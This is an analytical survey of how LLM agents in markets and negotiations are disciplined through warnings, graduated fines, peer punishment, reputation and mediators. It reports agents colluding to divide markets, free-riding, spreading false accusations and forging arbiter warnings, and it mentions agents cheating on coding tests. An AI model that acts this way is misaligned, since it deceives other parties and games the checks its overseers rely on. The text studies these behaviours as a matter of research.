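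To find out why warnings work, researchers could give toxic agents explicit payoffs and vary only the arbiter's message. The agents would need to know g, F and the arbiter's error rates. The explanations then predict different results:

| Message to the toxic agent | If it weighs costs | If it obeys instructions | If it reacts to any message |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No change | No change | No change |
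| Neutral placebo | No change | No change | Concedes |
| Request to compromise, no penalty | No change | Concedes | Concedes |
| Warning with too small a penalty | No change | Concedes | Concedes |
| Warning with a large enough penalty | Concedes | Concedes | Concedes |

A penalty is large enough if it exceeds g/(d − f). With a gain of 28 Mbps and the error rates for disagreeable agents, an agent that weighs the penalty against the gain should ignore a penalty of 30 Mbps but concede at 40 Mbps. An obedient agent should respond similarly to both. Real models may well mix these patterns, and the size of each change would then show how much each explanation contributes.

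*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) has the design that a placebo test needs. It compares games with and without non-binding messages while keeping the payoffs the same, and runs 100 pairs of agents in each condition.

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) multiplies every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by the same factor, which doesn't change which choice has the highest payoff. In the warning experiment, multiplying both g and F by ten should make no difference to an agent that weighs one against the other. If the agent concedes more, it's probably reacting to the size of the numbers.

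The experiment should also send warnings to honest agents, such as a low-cost operator's agent that rejects 50 Mbps because its principal would lose money. An agent that weighs the penalty against that loss would keep refusing unless the penalty was larger. An obedient agent might accept 50 Mbps because the arbiter told it to be more cooperative, and its principal would lose money through the arbiter's mistake. Obedience would make warnings effective against toxic agents, but also make mistaken warnings more harmful.

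If agents concede whenever they receive an official-looking warning, a hostile agent can forge one to win concessions. Chatzistefanidis and colleagues recommend cryptographic signatures on all agent messages, which would let a recipient check that a warning came from the arbiter, but not whether it was deserved.

### When everyone hears the warning

Agoran announces its verdicts to all participants, so a warning can also affect agents that did nothing wrong. There is some evidence that news of enforcement deters other agents. When Okamoto and colleagues told the purchasing assistants that a similar company had been fined, Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance rose from 8% to 92% in the condition with a small fine, and Gemini's rose from 12% to 80%. News that another company had escaped an audit tended to reduce compliance, although the drop was statistically significant for only two models. If a marketplace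 announces warnings that never lead to a fine, its agents may learn that hostile conduct goes unpunished.

Public warnings can also make honest agents suspicious of each other. In the consensus games of Berdoz and colleagues, mentioning possible saboteurs in the prompt cut the share of games in which honest Qwen3 14B agents reached valid consensus from 75.4% to 59.1%. That warning named no specific agent. A verdict that identifies one agent might cause less suspicion of the rest, but a false positive directs suspicion at an honest agent.

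A private warning would avoid both problems, but it couldn't deter other agents. Agoran's test didn't compare private warnings with public ones, so it doesn't show which are better.

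## Escalating from warnings to fines and suspension

Warnings may lose their effect if they never lead to a penalty, but a system that suspends agents at the first flag will suspend many honest ones. As a compromise, graduated sanctions start mild and become more severe with repeated violations.

The idea owes much to Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how farmers, fishers and herders manage resources they share. She compared systems that had lasted for generations with others that had collapsed, and in 1990 proposed eight principles that the lasting ones had in common, the fifth of which is graduated sanctions. In a chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), Ostrom recalls that this finding puzzled her. She had spent 15 years studying the police and knew the standard argument that the expected penalty must exceed the gain from an offence. Yet in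 many of these communities, the first penalty was far smaller than the gain from breaking the rules.

She argues that the first penalty mainly informs people. People sometimes break a rule by mistake or in hard times, and a token fine shows them that somebody noticed but still trusts them. It also reassures those who obey the rule only as long as others do, and who may stop cooperating if violations go unanswered.

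### Why a ladder may beat one harsh penalty

Escalating penalties limit the damage from false positives. If its errors are independent, Agoran's arbiter would wrongly flag half of all honest but disagreeable agents at least once in ten messages, and a system that suspends agents at the first flag would suspend that half. If the first flag brings a warning, the second a fine and the third a suspension, only about one in seven honest but disagreeable agents would be fined and one in 40 suspended. A toxic agent would still almost certainly be suspended.

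Mild threats are also easier to believe. If the network suspends one of two operators, the other loses its negotiating partner, so both may doubt that the network would do this over one hostile message. A small fine doesn't harm the innocent operator. An agent also still has something to lose after paying a fine, unlike one facing permanent exclusion.

The evidence from human communities is mixed. Ostrom's chapter cites a review of 33 studies, 24 of which supported her principles, but that count covers all eight principles together. *Taking sanctioning seriously* (De Moor, Farjam and colleagues, 2021) examines the written rules of 24 historical commons in the Netherlands, Spain and England. Some rules clearly set escalating penalties. In 1621, one Dutch common charged owners 6 stuivers for each sheep above their limit, double for a second offence, and an amount to be decided for a third.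 But such rules were rare. The ratio of graduated sanctions was 0.07 in the Dutch records, 0.01 in the Spanish and zero in the English, and more than half of the Dutch and Spanish rules carried no sanction at all. However, written records would miss a neighbour's informal warning, which may often have been the first step.

*Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (van Klingeren and Buskens, 2023) found that graduated sanctions worked better than strict ones in the long term in a laboratory game with people. In the simulations in *Strict or Graduated Punishment?* (Shimao and Nakamaru, 2013), graduated punishment produced more cooperation than strict punishment among randomly matched strangers, but less among fixed neighbours. In that model, though, the penalty grows with the size of the offence, not with the number of offences.

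### A ladder written as a program

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, built a ladder for language-model agents and tested it in a simulated market. They call it a governance graph, meaning a set of states that a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them:

| State | Consequence | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Active | None | Warning |
| Warning | A public notice, no charge | Active, Fined |
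| Fined | 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a $200 minimum | Active, Credited, Suspended |
| Credited | A short period of restored standing | Active |
| Suspended | No production for a fixed time, such as five rounds | Active |

Before the first round, the system publishes the graph and all its penalties in a file called the manifest. A program called the Oracle then checks public market data for four patterns: firms changing their output in the same direction at once, firms' quantities staying close together for several rounds, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on a single product. When a pattern crosses a set threshold, the Oracle opens a case and attaches the evidence. Agents can't persuade the Oracle to change its verdict because it doesn't use a language model.

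A second program, the Controller, applies the penalties. It can move a firm only along the steps declared in the manifest. It records every move, including those it blocks, in a log that nobody can edit. Each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the manifest, so an auditor can check which rules were in force.

A companion theory paper with the same main title, *Institutional AI* by Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), compares sanction ladders of different lengths. The shortest has only two states, active and suspended, and about three settings to choose, but it punishes a small pricing anomaly the same way as a cartel. Cautious firms may then avoid legitimate competition, while aggressive ones may accept an occasional suspension as part of doing business. Extra states allow a more proportionate response but give the designer more settings to get right. Adding a warning state raises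 the number of settings to about nine, and a fourth state raises it to at least 18.

### Why two firms would divide a market

The test market is a Cournot model, in which firms choose how much to produce and the total quantity sets the price. Two firms can each make two products, A and B. If the firms together make Q units of a product, each unit sells for 100 − Q/2 dollars. The first firm can make a unit of A for $40 and a unit of B for $50. The second firm's costs are reversed.

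If each firm chooses the quantities that earn it the most given the other's output, it makes 46.7 units of the product that costs it less to make and 26.7 of the other. Both products then sell for $63.33, and each firm earns $1,444 per round. If the firms instead divide the market, so that each makes 60 units of its lower-cost product and none of the other, prices rise to $70 and each firm earns $1,800.

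Either firm could then earn another $200 by also making 20 units of the other's product. Dividing the market therefore requires both firms to hold back, as in any social dilemma, but here customers want the cooperation to fail.

The firms' agents could not send each other messages. They saw past prices, quantities and profits, kept notes from round to round, and had instructions to maximise long-run profit.

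### One firm's way up the ladder

Under the ladder, each firm's prompt included a notice every round giving its own status and its rival's. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reprint several of these notices, including one sent to Firm 2 in round 25 of a game between two agents running OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. Firm 2 had reached the top fine rate of 100% and had paid $3,028.20 in total, including $1,442 in round 11.

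The earlier steps can be inferred from these figures. If Firm 2 made $1,442 in each round for which it paid a fine, the three rates give fines of $504.70, $1,081.50 and $1,442, which add up to exactly $3,028.20. Firm 2 must also have received a warning first, because the graph has no direct step from good standing to a fine.

Firm 2 could have lowered its fine rate from 100% to 75%. A firm earns a credit for two clean rounds in a row, and can use it to lower its rate by one step. A round counts as clean only if the market is not too concentrated, as measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. This is the sum of the firms' squared market shares, which is 0.5 when two firms split a product equally and 1 when one firm makes all of it. The limit for recovery is 0.65, which allows the larger firm up to about 77% of a product. When both firms compete, the index is about 0.54, so the limit leaves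 some room for a firm to favour the product it makes more cheaply.

But in round 25, Firm 2 had no clean rounds on record, so three fines had not reformed it. The notice it received also read "penalties are being applied to your profits", although its last fine had come 14 rounds earlier. The paper doesn't explain this gap. A firm that noticed it would have had good reason to take the threat less seriously.

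The fines are large enough to deter firms from dividing the market if the Controller imposes them often enough. At the lowest rate, a firm with a profit of $1,800 is fined $630, more than the $356 it gains per round by dividing the market. To cancel that gain, the Controller would have to fine about 56% of the rounds in which firms divide the market at the lowest rate, or 20% at the highest.

### What the ladder changed

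Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three versions of the market: one with no rules against collusion, one with a written prohibition in the firms' prompts, and one with the ladder. They used GPT-5 Mini, xAI's Grok-4 Fast and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, each playing against a copy of itself and against each of the others. They ran each of these six pairings 15 times in every version, for 90 runs per version.

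Each run received a collusion score from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), based on how far the firms' specialisation and the concentration of each product exceeded the competitive level.

| | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

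The ladder lowered the mean by 1.28 tiers, more than eight standard errors, and lowered it in all six configurations. A stricter test that counts each configuration as one observation gives a 3% probability of such a result arising by chance, the lowest possible with six pairs.

It is less clear that the ladder protected customers, because a high tier doesn't always mean high prices. In the 2024 experiment this one builds on, firms often made about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. That split would count as severe collusion on the scale, yet each product would sell for $57.50, less than the competitive price of $63.33.

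The profits raise the same doubt. Without rules, the two firms together earned an average of $79,829 per run, as much as two competing firms would earn in 27.6 rounds. The paper doesn't state how many rounds a run lasted, but the 2024 experiment had 50. If these runs lasted 28 rounds or more, the supposedly colluding firms earned less than competing firms would have. The paper reports a "profit excess" of 26.63, but that figure matches a comparison of a whole run's profit with one round's competitive profit, so it isn't evidence of high prices.

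These doubts concern what the tiers mean. They don't change the finding that agents specialised much less under the ladder.

### Was it the enforcement or the instructions?

The written prohibition banned collusion, market division and restricting output. It mentioned possible monitoring but no penalty. This makes it a norm in the terms that Pierucci and colleagues borrow from Ostrom. A rule adds an "or else", for example that a firm must choose its quantities independently or else receive a warning.

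The prohibition lowered the mean tier by only 0.08, about half a standard error. The mean fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini. With 15 runs in each group, either change could be due to chance.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that prohibitions do not bind agents that are under pressure to optimise. This may be true, but the ladder differed from the prohibition in more than its penalties. Its notices advised firms to "diversify across commodities" and gave their status every round, along with the number of clean rounds they still needed. The prohibition was a fixed instruction not to specialise but also to maximise their own profit, so a firm with lower costs for one product could not tell how much specialisation was too much.

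Clear instructions can work without any penalty. In Ozer and Nti's coding tasks, one precise sentence about what to do with a faulty test stopped all the cheating. Running the market with the ladder's notices but no fines would show whether the fines themselves matter.

The researchers also tuned the ladder, but they describe no similar effort to improve the wording of the prohibition. They tried several versions of the ladder in the same market, kept one that reduced severe collusion, and then collected new runs for the final results. During the tuning, they also varied the timing of credits and how prominently the notices displayed the fines, but they did not publish what difference this made.

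### What the counts say about warnings

Over the 90 runs with the ladder, the Controller issued 303 warnings and 427 fines. It suspended firms 12 times and refused 244 other suspension requests because the pattern had not lasted long enough. Firms earned 30 credits and spent 24. In 81 of the 90 runs, at least one firm received a sanction.

The number of fines shows that warnings often failed, even with a real penalty behind them, but it doesn't show how often. Firm 2 received three fines after what may have been a single warning. If every fined firm received three fines per warning, the 427 fines followed about 142 of the warnings, and the other 161 led to no fine. The published totals would also fit a case where every warning led to at least one fine, with an average of 1.4 each. Determining which case is right would require a log showing which warnings came before which fines.

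Even when no fine followed a warning, the firm might have diversified without the warning. Firms also knew that fines came next, so this experiment can't show what a warning would achieve alone. Agoran's test used warnings without fines, so it can't show what fines would add. Neither experiment compared warnings alone with warnings backed by fines.

Announcing the rules was rarely enough to prevent sanctions. From the start, every notice listed fines and suspension as possible penalties for violations, yet nine runs in ten still led to a sanction. The first sanction took effect around round 5 on average.

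Some of those sanctions may have been mistakes. The rule forbids coordination, but the Oracle has data only on quantities and market shares. A firm that specialises because its costs are lower can look the same as one that has tacitly agreed to stay out of its rival's market. The researchers set the thresholds to keep false positives low, but they didn't test the Oracle on firms known to be competing honestly.

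### Breaking up a cartel is easier than making a saboteur agree

The sanctions in this market were meant to break up cooperation between the firms, whereas sanctions in a negotiation are meant to help the parties agree. The experiment shows that agents change their behaviour under enforced penalties, but not that penalties can restore agreement when one party is a saboteur.

The colluding firms already had a reason to do what the Controller wanted, because each could gain $200 by entering the other's market, and the fines added to that incentive. A saboteur has no such reason, so the penalty would have to provide all of the incentive. A share of profits would also be the wrong penalty, because if the talks fail, there may be no profit to take a share of, and even the top rate of 100% would bring in only the $200 minimum.

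The evidence would also be weaker in a negotiation. The Oracle uses quantities and market shares, which are public. The equivalent in a negotiation would be a refusal, and escalating sanctions based on the number of refusals would also move an honest agent with a high acceptance threshold steadily towards suspension.

Suspension has a further drawback when there are only two parties. In the market, it gives the remaining firm a monopoly for several rounds, and in a negotiation it leaves the other side with nobody to make a deal with.

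Escalation also takes time. Agoran's shorter negotiations lasted at most four rounds, so they would have ended before the average first sanction in the Cournot market took effect. Pierucci and colleagues accept that immediate action may be better where a delay allows irreversible harm. A saboteur could also exploit the first step by causing trouble until warned, behaving until the warning expires, and then starting again. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list such unpenalized cycles among the loopholes that future tests should look for.

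They also acknowledge that a two-firm market leaves out contracts, private information and firms entering or leaving, and that agents may learn to stay just inside fixed thresholds. They propose tests with three or more firms, with open communication between firms, and in negotiations.

It also matters who imposes the escalating penalties. In Ostrom's successful communities, the users usually wrote the rules themselves, but language-model agents may not adopt rules that would help them. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents shared a simulated fishery that could run out of fish. They wrote laws as short computer programs, which could penalise excessive catches or remove an agent from the group, and then voted on them. They rejected laws that would have saved the group.

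## Punishment, reputation and exclusion by the agents themselves

Agents can also discipline each other without an arbiter. They can give up some of their own payoff to punish a wrongdoer, warn others about it or refuse to deal with it. Noh and Chang's agents did something similar when they refused a last-round offer, which left both sides with nothing.

Researchers usually study this kind of punishment with the public goods game. Four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whoever contributed it. If a player contributes c tokens and the pot holds C in total, that player ends the round with

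20 − c + 0.4C

A contributed token is worth 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the player who gives it up. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 32 tokens. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the three get 24 each and the free rider gets 44. Whatever the others do, a player earns 12 more by keeping all 20 tokens than by contributing them. Four operators that share a base station would face the same choice if each could pay for maintenance that benefits them all.

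### Who pays for the punishment?

In the version with punishment, players see what the others contributed and can then spend tokens on punishing them. Each token spent takes three from the target. Suppose three players contribute everything and the fourth free-rides. Five tokens of punishment cost the free rider 15, more than the 12 it gained. If it then contributes fully in the next round, each of the other three earns 8 more, so even a single player who spent all five tokens would recover them in that round.

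But the other two contributors gain the same 8 tokens without paying, so each of the three would rather leave the job to someone else, which is called second-order free riding. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) gives traders in a simulated market the same choice.

Another problem is that, in theory, selfish players who know when the game ends never punish or contribute. In the last round, punishment can't improve anyone's later behaviour, so a player who cares only about tokens won't spend any on it. Everyone can then free-ride safely in that round, which removes the reason to punish in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

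Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, found that people punish free riders heavily even when it costs them money and brings no material benefit. The further a player falls below the group's standard, the more punishment they receive. In the human data that *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* uses as a benchmark, the average contribution in the final round is 3.0 tokens without punishment and 15.2 with it.

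People also come to prefer groups that can punish. In 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let participants choose repeatedly between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and one whose members could not. Many initially avoided the group with rewards and punishments. According to the study's abstract, which Giberson (2006) quotes on an economics blog, everybody eventually joined it and cooperated strongly.

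### Language models face the same choice

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, adapted that experiment for seven agents, all running on the same model, over 15 rounds. Each round, every agent chose a group and decided how much of its 20 tokens to contribute. The program multiplied each group's pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among that group's members. Members of the sanctioning group could then spend up to 20 more tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on a punishment took away three.

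The agents could not talk, and their labels changed every round, so none could recognise a free rider from an earlier round. In the table, a free rider is an agent that contributed five tokens or fewer.

| | Average contribution | Chose sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Free riding | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006 study) | 18.3 | 92.9% in final rounds | 1.66 | Near zero in final rounds | Not given |
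| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 29.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 7.2% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 51.4% | 43.5 |
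| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 69.3% | 39.8 |

The last five rows are OpenAI reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. All five contributed less on average than the four conventional models. One o1-mini agent wrote that in the group without sanctions, "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff", which is correct for a single round.

However, not every reasoning model free-rode. At medium effort, o3-mini chose the sanctioning group every time and contributed about half its tokens. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from one game each, while the other models played five. The experiments ran in early 2025, so all of these models are now old.

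Every model rewarded more than it punished, whereas people mostly punished. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another. A punishment destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target, and the payoffs reveal how much was lost this way. Without any punishment, agents that contributed c tokens on average would earn 40 + 0.6c per round: their two allowances of 20 tokens, plus the surplus from the pot. (The payoffs only add up if agents in the other group received the second allowance too.)

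For o3-mini at high effort, that formula gives 47.5 tokens, but its agents earned only 37.0, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. GPT-4o almost never punished and had the highest payoff of any model.

These results don't show that the option to punish caused the cooperation. The agents chose their own groups, so models that would have cooperated anyway may have preferred the group with sanctions. Testing for causation would require running the same game with and without punishment.

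### When punishment lowers contributions

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (June 2026) makes that comparison over ten rounds of the four-player game described above, using Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes.

| Model size (parameters) | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 |
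| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 |
| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 |

Contributions fell slightly at every model size, while in people they rose by about 12 tokens. The agents also tended to punish the wrong targets. At three of the six sizes, agents that contributed more received clearly more punishment, by 0.41 to 0.62 points per extra token. Only the largest model clearly targeted low contributors. The study treats this pattern as tentative because it changed with model size and prompt wording. The study also understates total punishment because the software recorded unreadable answers as zero.

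When people punish generous players, they are often taking revenge for earlier punishment. The agents showed almost no sign of this. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it dealt out in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12.

The study concludes that the models don't compute retaliation, but the agents may simply not have known that they had been punished. According to the appendix, which is meant to reproduce every prompt exactly, an agent deciding whom to punish saw only the current round's contributions, not any punishment it had received earlier.

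The contribution prompts have a similar gap. None mentions that the other players can punish, and a threat can deter only an agent that knows about it. If the earnings shown in later rounds included the deductions, the agents would have seen unexplained losses, which might have discouraged them from contributing. The comparison with people therefore doesn't show how these models would respond to a punishment they had been told about.

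Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did tell their agents about the sanctions before asking for a contribution. They also offered rewards and a choice of group, and tested different, mostly larger models. Any of these differences could explain why some of their agents cooperated so well. The two studies are consistent, since the most successful models in the earlier one hardly punished.

A third experiment shows why contributions alone are a poor measure of success. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four different open-weight models play ten rounds with punishment. When the agents could exchange messages, contributions rose from 48% to 71%, but average payoffs fell from 184 to 128 tokens. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that agents that signalled an intention to cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment. In a related condition, one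 agent wanted to punish a player for contributing 10 tokens when others had contributed 12 to 15.

Simpler programs provide clearer evidence for punishment. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) simulated a shared resource with ten agents that followed fixed rules. Cooperation collapsed faster after the researchers switched punishment off. The study's language-model agents could also pay to punish each other, but the researchers didn't test them with punishment switched off.

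### Do agents choose to punish?

Agents that write their own rules may never propose paying to punish each other. Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, let groups of six agents propose rules and vote on them in three games. The agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. In 30 runs, they never proposed that members pay to punish each other. They preferred minimum contributions and appeals to fairness, though one of their rules set a 5% penalty for contributing too little.

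A separate search program tested many sets of rules and found one that required agents to spend a token punishing anyone who contributed less than the maximum. In the public goods game, this set scored 0.472 on a combined measure of productivity, survival and harm, while the rules the agents wrote themselves scored 0.376.

The agents may have had a good reason not to propose such a rule. An overseer eliminated the poorest player every ten rounds, so an agent that paid to punish others risked its own elimination, a risk the search program did not face.

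The rules it found were also inflexible. When Niranjani and colleagues changed the game so that each contributed token returned only 0.75 to the group as a whole, the rules still required everyone to contribute. They scored 0.477, while the agents' own rules scored 0.536. In the third game, where pairs of agents traded goods, neither set of rules did better than having none. That game is the closest of the three to a negotiation, so a rule that keeps agents contributing to a shared pool may do little to improve a bargain.

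In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), four cooperative agents were enough to keep one defector contributing without punishment, but groups with two defectors declined unless a manager could punish them.

### Cutting off agents with a bad reputation

An agent with other partners to choose from can stop dealing with a defector, which usually reduces the agent's own payoff less than punishing the defector would. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents RepuNet, a system built around this idea.

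After each encounter, an agent writes a short opinion of its partner, scores it from −1 to 1, decides whether to keep it as a contact, and updates a description of its own reputation. If the agent is particularly satisfied or dissatisfied, it can gossip about the partner to a third agent. The listener judges how credible the gossip is, partly from the gossiper's reputation, then updates its opinion of the agent being discussed and may cut its link to that agent. The language model makes all these judgements without a formula.

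Ren and colleagues tested RepuNet with 20 GPT-4o mini agents in three situations. The first was a prisoner's dilemma, in which two cooperators scored 3 each, two defectors scored 1 each, and a lone defector scored 5 while its partner scored 0. In the second, agents decided whether to join a scheme to save electricity. In the third, an investor trusted another agent to share the proceeds as promised. The table gives average cooperation over the last five rounds of five runs.

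| | Prisoner's dilemma | Electricity scheme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| No reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

These differences are large, and the prisoner's dilemma gave similar results with Qwen3 Plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But only ten of the 20 agents in that game had a self-interested persona, and the other ten had an altruistic one. Without RepuNet, only 9% of choices were cooperative, so most of the altruists must have stopped cooperating too. With RepuNet, 93% were cooperative. The altruists could account for at most 50 of those percentage points, so the self-interested agents must have cooperated at least 86% of the time.

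Gossip added little, probably because 20 agents that meet repeatedly can learn enough from direct experience. It also rarely served as a warning. In the electricity scheme, about 90% of the gossip was positive.

It is less certain that the risk of losing partners made the agents cooperate. RepuNet repeatedly prompts each agent to consider how others see it, which might encourage good behaviour even if no agent could cut a link. The version without reputations removed both the agents' opinions of themselves and their opinions of each other, so it can't separate the two effects.

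### Gossip among selfish agents

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested gossip without altruists. In their donation game, a donor can give up c tokens so that a recipient gains b, where b is larger than c. Each then switches roles and moves on to a new partner, and no pair meets twice. A recipient therefore can't repay its donor, but it can post a public message about what the donor did, in one of five tones from approving to harshly critical.

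Suppose donors help only agents with a clean record. An agent that donates now pays c and receives b in the next round, while an agent that refuses saves c but gets nothing when its turn comes. If γ is the value the agent places on a token in the next round compared with one today, donating pays when

γb ≥ c

For example, if giving up one token provides three to the recipient, an agent should donate as long as it values a token next round at least a third as much as a token now. This works only if the game has no known last round. Otherwise, selfish agents refuse to donate in the last round, which removes their reason to donate in the round before, and so on back to the first, as happens with punishment.

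Zhu and colleagues ran the game with eight models. Without gossip, six of them never donated, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite donated 8% of the time and GPT-4o mini 36%. With gossip, the rates ranged from 60% to 100%. Results for the weaker models varied a lot between the five runs, so their exact ranking isn't reliable.

With gossip, DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode went from never donating to always donating, and OpenAI's o4-mini went from donating 0% of the time to 98%. When the game had a known end, reasoning models mostly refused to donate even with gossip. Zhu and colleagues argue that such models respond to incentives rather than being inherently selfish.

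This would also explain much of the free riding that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues saw. Their agents got new labels every round, so neither generosity nor free riding could affect an agent's reputation. But no reasoning model took part in both experiments, so the explanation still needs a direct test.

### False accusations

Gossip gives a malicious agent another way to harm others. Zhu and colleagues added two attackers that praised each other, spread false criticism of everybody else and never donated. With most of the models, the honest agents still earned more than the attackers. These honest agents compared the gossip with their own experience, discounted the accusations and stopped donating to the liars.

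These attackers were fairly easy to catch because they also refused to donate. A subtler saboteur could donate reliably and lie about only one victim. Its own record would be clean, and the victim couldn't prove its innocence because only the donor and the recipient see what happened. RepuNet might make such a lie more damaging, because its listeners give more weight to gossip from agents with a good reputation.

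An honest agent can damage its own reputation by refusing to deal with a cheat. Suppose one operator breaks an agreement and another then refuses to share capacity with it. A reputation system that only counts refusals will lower the second operator's score too. Others may then refuse to deal with the second operator, which lowers their own scores.

Game theorists avoid this by judging a refusal according to the other party's record, so that turning away a known cheat doesn't hurt the refuser's reputation. Gossip in ordinary language can do the same by giving the reason for the refusal. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had been told what the numbers meant, and several models did worse even when they had been told.

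### A new name after a bad record

Reputation deters an agent only if the agent has to keep the same identity. Defectors could not start again under a new one in either RepuNet's tests or the gossip experiment. But in an open marketplace, the owner of an agent with a bad reputation might register another with the same model and prompt.

With the payoffs from RepuNet's prisoner's dilemma, a defector that changes its name after every round could avoid its bad reputation and earn 5 per round from partners that trust newcomers. An honest agent that cooperates with other honest agents earns only 3.

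One solution is to charge a registration fee for every new name. If the fee is more than 2 tokens, a defector that earns 5 tokens per round under a new name each time no longer does better than an honest agent that earns 3. An honest agent pays the fee only once, but the fee could still keep out small firms or people who need an agent for a single deal.

Another solution is to distrust newcomers. Suppose an established agent defects against a newcomer, which has to cooperate anyway to earn its place and so gets nothing in its first round. A defector that keeps changing its name would then alternate between 0 and 5 tokens, averaging 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would earn from mutual cooperation. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem for online communities in 2001 and concluded that some distrust of newcomers is unavoidable when identities are free. In this example, every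 honest newcomer loses the 3 tokens it would have earned in its first round if others had trusted it.

A marketplace can mostly avoid this problem by attaching the record to the principal instead of the agent. A mobile operator needs a licence and can't easily come back as a different company, so its next agent could inherit the bad record. The principal would then also be responsible for an agent that misbehaved because of a faulty model or prompt.

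### When the group needs the offender's consent

Exclusion works best when there are plenty of other partners. In the MIT tournament, agents could walk away from the ruthless negotiator and bargain with another agent, but two operators that share a base station don't have that option.

Refusal can still restrain a greedy agent, because a greedy agent wants a deal and the other side gives up less by refusing a greedier demand. If the seller of the travel package demands $999 from a buyer who will pay up to $1,000, refusing costs the buyer $1 and the seller $89. At $960, refusing would cost the buyer $40 and the seller $50, so the threat to refuse is much less believable.

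The threat of exclusion does not deter a saboteur, because it is trying to make the negotiation fail. If the deal requires the saboteur's consent, excluding it from the talks causes that failure. The group could change the voting rule so that the others can proceed alone, but this helps only if the saboteur contributes nothing essential. In the sports-complex game, the other five parties could agree to ignore a hostile ministry, but they would still need its grant.

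## Mediators and contracts that make an agreement binding

Unlike punishment and exclusion, which take effect after an agent has misbehaved, a mediator or a contract can change the agents' options beforehand, so that they gain more by keeping an agreement than by breaking it. A mediator that only suggests a compromise doesn't do this, since the agents are free to ignore it. Other mediators make the agents' moves for them.

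### A mediator that only gives advice

Maestro's mediator gives advice. It gets help from an optimisation program, which simulates the negotiation to work out where the talks should settle. In the simulation, each agent's demand x changes in small steps:

new x = old x + η(∇Uᵢ + ∇U₀)

Here ∇Uᵢ is the direction that improves the agent's own result, ∇U₀ is the direction that improves the whole group's result, and η sets the step size. (The paper prints a minus sign, which would be right if U measured costs.) The program stops when the steps become negligible.

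Chatzistefanidis and colleagues compared three designs, running 100 negotiations with each, in groups of 2, 5 or 10 agents and with at most four rounds. Without an optimiser, the language models missed the computed figure by 8 Mbps on average. The error shrank when the models received an optimiser's figure as a suggestion and disappeared when they received it as a firm direction.

The perfect result is almost guaranteed, because the researchers measured the error against the optimiser's own output, so a model that copies the optimiser's figure scores perfectly even if the figure is unfair. Chatzistefanidis and colleagues prefer to treat the figure as advice rather than an order because only the language model can interpret what the parties write. If an operator explained that a hospital depended on its connection, the optimiser wouldn't take this into account unless somebody had included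 it in the formula.

The test also can't show how much of the improvement came from the mediator, since the negotiating agents had their own optimisers. The researchers report that groups of every size converged in about four rounds, but negotiations were limited to four rounds, so larger groups could not have taken longer.

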